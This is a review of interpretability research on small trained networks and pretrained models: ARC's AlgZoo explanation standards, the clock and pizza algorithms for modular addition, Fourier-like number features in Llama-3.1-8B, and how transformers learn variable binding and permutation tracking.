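How much of a network does an explanation have to cover? In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, proposed an exacting answer. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. In the family that ARC studied longest, a network reads a list of numbers one at a time and then gives the position of the second-largest. Here the recurrence is in the network itself. After reading the number $x_t$, it updates a short list of internal values, $h$, by

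$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\right),$$

where $W^{hh}$ and $W^{hi}$ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights. Running the network on random inputs and counting its errors also gives an estimate, but not an explanation in this sense.

*Error against compute* tests whether the reasoning estimates as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on small networks. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take under 30 million, which is enough to estimate its accuracy with an error of about 0.2 percentage points.

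*Surprise accounting* counts in bits how much luck an explanation leaves unaccounted for. If an argument depends on the sign of a weight that could as easily have been negative as positive, checking the sign adds one bit to the total. Any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the argument is complete adds more. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it.

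The 10-parameter network has two internal values and reads two numbers, so finding the second-largest means finding the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand, in which the two internal values end up as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. For the inputs 3 and 5 they are 2 and 0, which means the first number is smaller. The trained network is nearly the same. Its output is linear within each of six regions of possible inputs. In four of them it can't go wrong. In the other two it compares the numbers using weights that match to about one part in 2,048. This mismatch should cause one error in roughly 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the actual rate. The explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for the four safe regions and 22 for the two near-matches. ARC thinks the total of 40 plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went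 into the network.

The 32-parameter network has four internal values, takes three inputs, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would already take too much work to count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

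The 432-parameter network has sixteen neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could explain some of its neurons. One pair keeps track of the largest number so far. One neuron holds the maximum before the latest input, and the other holds the amount by which the latest input exceeds it. After 3, 1, 5 they hold 3 and 2, which add up to 5. Other neurons use the maximum of the list with one number left out. This is useful because the maximum drops to the second-largest number only when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which is right 99% of the time.

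ARC explained five of the trained network's sixteen neurons, but several obstacles prevented a fuller account. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections. ARC also built a network by hand that performs the same task, but could not match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones. The descriptions of the five neurons are approximations, and ARC did not work out how their errors add up. Checking the network's linear regions one at a time is also infeasible, because their number grows exponentially with depth and the network applies ReLU ten times to process ten inputs.

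By these standards, nobody has come close to explaining the recurrence transformers. Chen and colleagues' standard network has about 42 million parameters, nearly 100,000 times as many as the network that ARC could not explain. Their tests on random inputs can show that a network uses the shortcut at a certain position, but not how its weights compute it. That may be enough to compare the formulas these networks use with those a large model uses, but not to compare the parts that compute them.

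### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. The first replies came in the comments on *AlgZoo*, where one commenter described four neurons using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. This description accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those neurons' activations, but the commenter had not looked at ten other neurons and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

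Martin Keane found that almost every ablation hurt accuracy badly, so the network seems to rely on all its neurons. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the smaller numbers cause the errors. Keane also found that the network encodes its answer differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. Another commenter asked for an accuracy estimate based on this description, and pointed out that Keane would have to derive the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane responded with a calculation that merges the later steps into a single matrix once the active neurons are known. The calculation needs a different matrix for every pair of positions, and Keane was unsure whether it met the terms of the challenge.

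ARC itself turned to networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. They start with statistics of the inputs, such as means and covariances, and calculate how each layer changes them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the error was in some cases over 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation.

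The method struggles as networks get deeper. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up a public contest to improve on it. The networks in the first phase had 32 layers, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the next phase to give the alternative to sampling a better chance. The 432-parameter network is a poor fit for the method because it is trained, narrow and ten steps deep. When ARC announced the contest in mid-2026, it still described good estimates for trained networks as difficult "even for tiny models". As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have met the AlgZoo challenge.

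### One task family, many solutions

Chen and colleagues also found that learning is sensitive to the mix of training data. In one experiment, a network learned a rule from 30% of its sequences, but failed to learn that rule when they added 5% of the sequences of a second rule. Adding a larger amount of data from another rule could help. The network could not learn the second rule from 30% of its sequences alone, but could when they added half of the first rule's sequences. These results come from single runs, but averages over four runs with different random seeds also show that the effect of extra data can change direction.

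Labels made learning much easier with two-number rules. With three-number rules, however, networks stayed near chance on the labelled version but reached 95% accuracy on some pairs of hidden rules. The reversal is explained by a shortcut, which is to subtract consecutive steps so that terms cancel. This works only if both steps follow the same rule, and in the labelled version the rule can change at every step.

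This kind of variation also occurs outside transformers and arithmetic. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) examined thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision tasks and found that networks that perform equally well can have very different internal solutions.

Transformers thus learn no single algorithm for linear recurrences, so it makes little sense to ask whether a large language model has it. A pretrained model differs from these small networks in its data, loss and training order, each of which changed what the small networks learned. The toy results are more useful as a list of candidate algorithms, such as the original rule, a shortcut with a known delay, or a direct jump over missing numbers. Random inputs can distinguish these candidates without access to a model's internals.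 Chen and colleagues' networks had the rules in their weights and could apply them to random numbers, but a pretrained model would usually have to infer the rule from the prompt. The prompt would therefore have to establish the rule before breaking it with random numbers.

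## Looking for the modular-addition algorithm in a large language model

A recurrence of one step is a single sum. Researchers can explain how a small transformer computes this sum modulo a fixed number in more detail than they can explain how one computes any of the longer recurrences in the previous section. Modular addition is therefore a good test of whether a mechanism found in a toy model also exists in a pretrained one.

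### Addition as rotation

Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. On a clock face, one turns the hand to 10 and then onwards by the angle that stands for 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a similar procedure in a one-layer transformer that they had trained to add numbers modulo 113. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised them, and only after about 10,000 passes through the data did it get the other pairs right, a delay that researchers call grokking. For two inputs $a$ and $b$, the trained network works as follows:

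1. It turns each number into a point on a circle, $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$, the frequency, is how many times the point goes round as $a$ runs from 0 to 113.
2. Its attention and MLP add the two angles by multiplying coordinates. The cosine of the combined angle is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines, and a matching identity gives its sine.
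3. It scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The last step is necessary because a single frequency on its own separates some answers poorly. The network's five main frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is eight too high scores only about 1.4.

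Five cosines of this form explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved performance.

Recurrent networks can learn the same solution. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one on addition modulo 113 and found six main frequencies, none of which were among the five above. Removing any one frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or more, but removing four cut it to 28%. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model.

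### The pizza algorithm

A circle in the activations does not show which algorithm a network uses. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the procedure above the clock and described a second algorithm, the pizza, which also places numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line, so the network can compute the sum by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices.

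The method fails when the inputs lie opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies. In one pizza network, accuracy rose from 33% with one circle to 91% with three.

The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights so that they no longer depended on the input, the network learned the pizza algorithm. Its score for the right answer depended on the distance between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Changing the width or the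 attention strength could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and some networks learned neither.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, where moving halfway round from August would also give February.

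The model's errors suggest that it doesn't add months by rotating around a 12-month circle. It answered every question about months correctly when the sum was at most 12, but its accuracy was 55% when the sum went past December. Rotation would treat both cases alike, because a circle has no last month.

To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a form of patching that first learns which few directions in the residual stream carry a given piece of information. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping two prompts' starting months, or the number of months to add, changed the answer as predicted in more than 90% of tests. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, but swapping the result now worked. A circle of months did not reliably appear at the final position until layers 22 to 25.

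They then patched between different tasks. When they copied the result for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Across all such prompts, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching their results produced different numbers. Even when the model had named the wrong month, as it did for "twenty months after October", patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. Patching in the other direction turned the result of 6 + 8 into February.

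The model stores the sum as several angles at once, as in the toy, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. (A feature has period 10 if it repeats every ten numbers.) Dividing 14 by these periods leaves remainders of 0, 4, 4, 14, 14 and 14. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to read these angles from ordinary sums. They could then steer the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours by changing the angles along the directions the probes found. The features therefore influence the answer. However, the change had to be large, which suggests that the features may not determine the answer alone.

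Much of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its MLP. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero left it at 86%. Sixteen of the 28 also matter for months and 15 for weekdays. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the angle with its own period. Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model's predictions shift towards neighbouring numbers.

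Weekdays fit less well. The patching results make sense only if Monday counts as 5, while steering works best when Saturday counts as 0, and Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for either numbering. They did not study how the model turns 14 into February, and they caution that the mechanism may be specific to Llama-3.1-8B.

### One researcher's replication

In *Algorithms in a real LLM* (2026), Yudin, an independent researcher working alone, directly compared the same Llama model with a toy model that has two layers and 4.8 million parameters and divides modulo 97. Division can use the same circles as addition, because a network can replace numbers with exponents and subtract them. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 6 has exponent 3 and 2 has exponent 2. Dividing 6 by 2 then means subtracting the exponents, 3 − 2 = 1, which gives 3¹ = 3.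 *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that small transformers use exponents in this way to multiply.

Llama was right 3% of the time on the toy model's task, against about 1% for guessing. Its accuracy was 56% modulo 5 and 100% modulo 3. At 3% accuracy, Llama has no working algorithm to compare with the toy model's. Training on general text probably does little to teach a model division modulo 97. Feucht and colleagues likewise found that Llama did worse on explicit "(a + b) mod 12" questions than on equivalent questions about months.

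Yudin found the same six periods in layer 18, and steering them produced the intended answer in 60% of ordinary sums, 55% of weekday questions and 65% of month questions. But removing the 12 directions the probes had identified (a sine and a cosine for each period) lowered weekday accuracy only from 69% to 67%. New probes then found more directions with the same periods, and exhausting them took about 36 dimensions. This suggests that layer 18 holds several copies of the angles.

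The evidence for copies across layers is weaker. Yudin trained new probes at each layer and removed the directions they found, one layer at a time. Doing this at layer 18, 19 or 20 lowered weekday accuracy to about 25%, which Yudin takes as a sign that each layer holds a nearly independent copy. But if other layers held copies, removing one should do less damage. Removing the directions at all eight layers from 15 to 22 left accuracy at 29%, no worse than removing them at one. This looks more like a single signal passing along the residual stream. The results at layer 18 also differ for unexplained reasons, as removing 12 directions lowered accuracy by two points in one experiment and by at least 45 in another. Under either interpretation, 29% is twice the rate of guessing, so the model must have some other way to count.

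Control was also harder in Llama. In the toy model, steering all seven main frequencies together gave the intended answer 95–100% of the time, while steering one alone worked 1.7% of the time. Replacing the activation with the average activation for the desired answer always worked. In Llama, steering layer 18 alone succeeded 44% of the time on weekdays and 60% on months. When Yudin steered layers 18 to 22 simultaneously, each at the strength Feucht and colleagues had used for one layer, success fell to 6% on weekdays and 0% on months.

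Gentler steering, at half the strength and in one layer, succeeded 65% of the time on weekdays and 79% on months. Yudin could also move the answer smoothly from Monday to Friday by following a curve through the average activations for each day, whereas a straight line between the same endpoints produced Sunday halfway along. The five-layer failure therefore shows that steering too strongly breaks Llama, and there is no equivalent test in a two-layer toy. The single-layer results are a fairer comparison, but they also fall well short of the toy's results.

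### One method or many rules

Other studies of ordinary addition disagree about which parts of a model do the adding. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, after further training on sums. For 15 + 93, some parts of the model raised the scores of all numbers near 108, and others raised those of all even numbers. Removing the slow (long-period) waves from the MLPs' output cut accuracy from 99.7% to 36%. Removing the fast waves from the attention output instead cut it to 78%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLPs mostly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mostly works out remainders such as the last digit.

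Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, divides the work differently. Attention mainly brings the two numbers to the final position, and MLPs add them. They describe each number as a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Patching in a fitted helix restored 86% as much of the correct answer's score as patching in the real activation. They argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B all use the clock algorithm.

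Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence does not fully support that conclusion. They could not isolate the step that combines the two angles, which distinguishes the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm. They also found that the helix for the sum influenced the answer less in Llama than in the other two models.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, doubt that language models use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied the four basic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and describe the models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an input is even. Many such rules each add a little to the right answer's score, and together they pick it out. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons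 in each of 16 layers were enough for most of the model's accuracy on an operation, and Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a rule. Disabling one type of rule lowered accuracy on the questions it applied to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

Part of this disagreement comes from describing the same behaviour in different ways. A neuron that responds to even sums can be described by that rule or as a wave with period 2. A rule for results between 150 and 180 serves much the same purpose as the slow waves in GPT-2-XL. The same holds for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to a review of the paper, the model adds with features that resemble entries in a lookup table. One responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5.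 A circle with period 10 would give the same last digit by rotation instead of a stored entry.

It is unclear whether the rules form one general method. The 28 neurons in layer 18 suggest that some do, because they divide neatly by period and serve several tasks, but they cover only one layer and one operation. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix described GPT-J's activations less well for multiplication and whole-number division than for addition. Llama may therefore have a fairly orderly method for addition and a looser collection of rules for other arithmetic.

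### Where the periods come from

The periods 2, 5 and 10 can arise without any arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found them in the number embeddings (the vectors that stand for numbers at the input) of every language model it examined, and in older word embeddings. The same periods appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text, probably because people write round numbers more often.

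A periodic pattern in number embeddings may also be useless for arithmetic. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had a stronger wave with period 10 than the transformer's, but a linear probe could not read a number's last digit from them better than chance. The transformer's embeddings scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They also proved that a periodic pattern is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to succeed. A match in periods between a toy and a large model is therefore weak evidence of a shared algorithm, and the case for Llama rests instead on patching, steering and ablation.

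Training on addition alone may not produce these features. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on ordinary sums, it reached 94.4% accuracy without them, and its errors were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when it started with number embeddings from a pretrained model. A toy model of ordinary addition would have been a worse guide to pretrained models than the toy model of modular addition. Circular representations suit modular addition because its numbers wrap around, whereas pretrained models can learn periods of 2, 5 and 10 from ordinary text.

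The toy models and Llama share a general form of representation, in which several angles with different periods together identify a number. A researcher who knew the toy models could have guessed this about Llama, but would probably have guessed the circuit wrong, because Llama uses decimal periods and adds first, then converts the sum to a month. The researcher would also have expected the result to be easier to steer than it is.

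## Variable binding and state tracking in models trained on synthetic tasks

Modular addition takes one step, but tasks with several steps also let researchers study where a network stores each intermediate result and how that result moves from one place to the next. Two studies from 2025 show this in some detail for small transformers, one using chains of variable assignments and the other using lists of rearrangements.

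### Sixteen assignments and a query

For *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer on 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable to a digit or to an earlier variable, as in b = 8 or q = b. The last line, such as #z:, names the variable whose value the model must output. The answer is one to four hops away, and each distance is equally common. The remaining lines form distractor chains, some of which branch off the queried chain.

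In early experiments with simpler programs, networks found shortcuts such as choosing the value at the root of the longest chain. Wu, Geiger and Millière therefore made the probability of extending a chain proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three lines was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. This puts several long chains in the same program, so a network can no longer rely on length to find the answer.

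The network has 12 layers of eight heads each and 37.8 million parameters. It was trained from random weights on 450,000 of these programs, 15 times each, and no other data.

### From guessing digits to following chains

For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit. Its accuracy was about 12%, close to the 10% it would get by guessing. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there until about step 14,000. During this plateau, the network mostly gave the digit on line 1, or the digit on line 2 if there was one. It was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2.

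These rules do well because the first line has no earlier variable to refer to, so it always contains a digit, and long chains tend to start there. They do worst on one-hop programs, where the answer can be on any line. In the third phase the network learned to follow chains, and its accuracy on new programs climbed to 99% and eventually above 99.9%. Six runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases. Another network trained without 10% of the variable-number combinations did just as well.

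Chain-following may have come so late because frequent symbols interfered with it, an explanation suggested by *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026). An attention head's weights add up to one, and the training signal that would raise a token's weight is proportional to the weight it already has. If a head gives nearly all its weight to a symbol such as =, a useful token whose score is 5 lower gets a weight of about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, and a correspondingly weak signal. In a small transformer trained on synthetic code, variable binding appeared sooner when Zhao and Du suppressed the training signal from such symbols, and later when they added noise to the signal from the variables. They did not test the network with the 17-line programs. In that network, the line-1 rule may also have delayed chain-following, since it already got many of the programs right.

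### Following one value through the layers

Suppose a program contains `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, with distractors in between, and ends with `#z:`. Wu, Geiger and Millière traced the 8 through the model by replacing activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from a version of the program where the 8 was a different digit. In this program, the tokens that mattered were the right-hand sides of the three assignments, followed by the `z` and the colon of the query.

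Averages over many programs show roughly when the value is at each token and which heads move it to another token. The label 6.5 means layer 6, head 5.

| Layers | Where the 8 is | Heads that copy it onwards |
|---|---|---|
| up to 6 | the 8 in b = 8 | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| 7–8 | the b in q = b | mainly 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| 8–9 | the q in z = q | mainly 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| 10 | the z in #z: | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |
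| output | the colon after z | |

The network copies the finished value forward from line to line rather than working back from the query through the names. Each hop takes about one layer, which is slower than pointer doubling. Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the value has a similar form at each line it reaches. The network also represents numbers and variable names separately. Wu, Geiger and Millière found 10 directions in the residual stream for the number and 26 for the name. Swapping only the components along these directions between two programs had the intended effect 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

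The trace is less complete for the longest chains. In four-hop programs, the patching signal disappeared after the second line of the chain.

Wu, Geiger and Millière also tried to read the program's whole state, the current value of every variable, from the activations at the end of each line. Their best probe recovered 31% of the assigned values and the complete state only 9% of the time. Their conclusion that the network tracks only the bindings it needs for the answer can't be quite right, because the network processes the program from left to right, and its activations at the line q = b are therefore the same whichever variable the last line queries. If the 8 reaches that line when the query is z, it also reaches it when the query is another variable and the line is a distractor. The probes more likely failed because they were used to read all the values from one place, while the network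 keeps them at separate lines. Pretrained models may work differently, since Tang and colleagues found that these models gather the information relevant to a box only when the box is queried.

### The first-line rule that stayed

The final network kept the first-line rule it learned early in training. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has at least two hops, layer 1 still copies the digit directly to the colon at the end of the program. Patching the colon just after that layer changed the answer more than 80% of the time throughout training. The line-2 rule was active only early in training. The chain-following mechanism developed on top of the first-line rule and overrides that rule when it would give the wrong answer. Wu, Geiger and Millière do not show what triggers the override.

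This leftover isn't visible at 99.9% accuracy, but it shows up in programs of other lengths. On programs of 2 to 25 lines, the network stayed accurate as long as the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, which were the cases the network had learned first, accuracy fell sharply in programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, even though the network had a mechanism that could follow chains at those lengths.

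The results on longer chains are harder to interpret. The network had trained on chains of at most four hops but remained accurate up to 13, provided the answer was not on the first two lines. At one hop per layer, a 12-layer network should run out of layers before that, so perhaps it merges some of the links. The test may also have been easier than it looks. If these programs had the usual 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain that starts on line 3 or later takes up at least 13 of the last 14 lines. With so few distractors left, a network could often find the right digit without following every link.

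A task with only one lookup produces a different kind of binding. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on problems such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?, with addition modulo 59. The first layer copies each variable's name to the position of its assigned number, and copies the names in the sum to the final position. The second layer matches the names and retrieves the numbers, which an MLP then adds. The network learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up variables, and it used the same addition circuit for both. On its own, that circuit got 99.94% of the sums right. Here too the later skill was built on an earlier one, but the earlier one was a correct procedure rather than a guess.

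### Two ways to compose swaps

Li and colleagues gave their networks lists of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and trained them to output the current order after each one. They found two algorithms, which a list of four swaps can illustrate. Suppose the objects start in the order ABC, and the list swaps the first two places, then the last two, then repeats both swaps. Applying the swaps one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB.

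The associative algorithm merges neighbours. The first two swaps together move the front object to the back, which turns ABC into BCA. The last two swaps do the same. Moving the front object to the back twice gives CAB, so two rounds of merging are enough. In general, the entry for position $t$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1},$$

where writing two entries side by side means doing the first rearrangement and then the second. After $\ell$ layers, each position covers the last $2^\ell$ rearrangements, so a list of 100 takes seven layers.

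In the parity-associative algorithm, the network first computes whether the total number of swaps is even or odd. The four swaps here make an even total, which leaves three of the six possible orders: ABC, BCA and CAB. The network then needs one more piece of information to choose among them, such as the object in last place, since only CAB ends in B. Computing parity takes a fixed number of layers at any length, like the light switch in the depth theorems, while the network works out the remaining information by merging, as in the first algorithm. Different networks represented this information in different ways. Li and colleagues do not specify how the networks combine it, and they suspect that the method is brittle, perhaps partly memorised.

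### How patching tells them apart

To distinguish the algorithms, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a list and ran the network on the altered list. They then copied in the original activations for the first few positions, one layer at a time, and checked whether the network gave its original answer.

With eight rearrangements, an associative network holds the relevant information about the first one at position 1, then at position 2, then 4 and finally 8. The number of positions one has to restore therefore doubles with each layer. It would grow by one per layer in a network that worked through the list in order, and would jump from one to all eight in a network that combined everything at once.

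In parity-associative networks, the number of positions doubles in the same way if the change preserves the parity of the final order. If the change flips the parity, the early layers have already passed the wrong parity to the last position, so restoring only some of the earlier positions brings back the rest of the answer but not its parity. Averaged over both cases, the patching results have a wide middle region where the original answer is about half restored.

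Probe results were consistent with this. Probes could read the parity from early layers in parity-associative networks, but only at the last layer or not at all in associative ones. Some heads in the parity-associative networks attended mainly to the odd rearrangements. In one network for three objects, the clearest such head did so at 90% of the list lengths tested, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative network.

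Li and colleagues found no network that processed the steps one at a time or all at once, although in theory a fixed number of layers would be enough for three objects. They also caution that a network using one of the algorithms must show the corresponding patterns, but that finding those patterns doesn't prove the network uses the algorithm. For example, one tree-like attention pattern had extra and crossing branches that a clean version of the associative algorithm lacks.

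Associative and parity-associative networks both did well up to about the length of their training lists and then failed abruptly, but associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer lists. Parity-associative networks still got the parity right at lengths where they had lost the exact order. Parity thus resembles the first-line rule in being an easy feature that the network keeps using within a fuller solution. Parity is safer because it always gives correct information about the answer, whereas the digit on line 1 often has nothing to do with the query.

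### What decides which algorithm a network learns

Architecture and starting weights had the largest effect on which algorithm a model learned, and size had little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which algorithm a model learned. The algorithm could be identified early in training, because parity-associative models first learned the parity for all 100 positions and then the exact order, while associative models improved at both together.

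Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a network learned by changing what it trained on first. Networks that first trained on parity alone became parity-associative, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. Other networks first learned to predict artificial documents whose words were the six rearrangements of three objects, clustered by topic. These networks always became associative, even though predicting the documents didn't require composing rearrangements. Starting with documents of random words, or with short lists that were later lengthened, made no difference.

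Chance also affects how transformers learn to sort. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers. Depending on the initial weights, a network either needed its second attention layer or could do without it. Both kinds sorted ordinary lists of 16 perfectly, but only the kind that used both layers could sort longer ones. The other kind failed when the numbers were consecutive, which is rare in short random lists and common in long ones. When the task was to find the smallest number, the simpler solution worked better on longer lists. Neither a solution's complexity nor its training accuracy therefore predicts whether it will work on longer lists.

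### Pretrained, fine-tuned and trained from scratch

The variable-binding network and the networks in *Assign and Add* and the sorting study were never trained on ordinary text. By default, Li and colleagues started with Pythia-160M, which had been pretrained on a large text collection called the Pile, and fine-tuned it on rearrangements. For comparison, they also fine-tuned pretrained GPT-2 models and trained GPT-2 and Pythia models from random weights. They used random starting weights for their runs on topic documents and for all their parity runs except the one with pretrained Pythia.

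Li and colleagues started with pretrained models, but they fine-tuned them enough to install a new algorithm, so the study does not establish what pretraining teaches. The models went through about 900,000 lists 20 times, with 100 correct answers per list, or about 1.8 billion answers in all. The comparison with random weights shows that pretraining influences which algorithm a Pythia model ends up with, but not that the model used either one before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues leave open whether models also use these mechanisms to track situations in natural language.

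There is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce, in the networks studied, a mechanism that follows references and one that merges rearrangements in pairs, without components designed for either. The evidence is broader for the two rearrangement algorithms, which appeared in two model families and at several sizes. For variable binding, the six runs have similar learning curves, but the heads in the table come from one network.

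### Features of the training data

Several features of the training data could have produced these mechanisms, and most of them are unusual in ordinary text.

| Feature | Variable programs | Rearrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the problem | one to four hops, in equal shares | always 100 steps |
| Values | one digit, one token | one state token per step |
| Correct answers in training | one per program | one after every step |
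| Repetition | 450,000 programs, 15 times | 900,000 lists, 20 times |
| Natural language | none | none, except in earlier pretraining |

Because the depths are balanced, a quarter of the programs need four hops. Such chains are probably much rarer in real code, and a network could perform well overall without learning to follow them. Exoo and colleagues' results suggest that these proportions matter, since their network learned to add two variables only when such sums were at least about a fifth as common in training as sums of plain numbers.

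When a value is a single token, an attention head can copy all of it in one step. A longer value, such as a file name or a sentence, would need several coordinated copies, and none of these studies tested that.

Leaving out natural language removes much of what competes for the network's attention. When Zhao and Du removed frequent function words from a simple natural-language binding task, the network learned it sooner. But code-like text does not guarantee success. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote the rearrangement task as code that occasionally prints the current state, and transformers failed to learn it.

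Repeating a small set of examples can speed up learning. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to find the parity of six bits in a 20-bit input without being told which six. Training repeatedly on 16,384 examples took about a hundredth of the computation needed with all of the roughly one million possible inputs. They attribute this to chance imbalances in the small sample, which change how fast the layers grow relative to one another. It is unknown whether repetition also changes which algorithm a network learns.

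Training on intermediate answers also helps. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers to add up to 20 numbers modulo 5. The networks needed about 2 million examples when they had to give the running total at each number, as in the rearrangement study, but only 1,700 when they could read all the numbers before writing out the running totals. When they were trained on the final total alone, they learned only the smallest problems. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that transformers learn largely separate solutions for different lengths. This is hard to reconcile with a single merging procedure that works for every length, although training on lists with an answer at every step may encourage transformers to share a solution across lengths.

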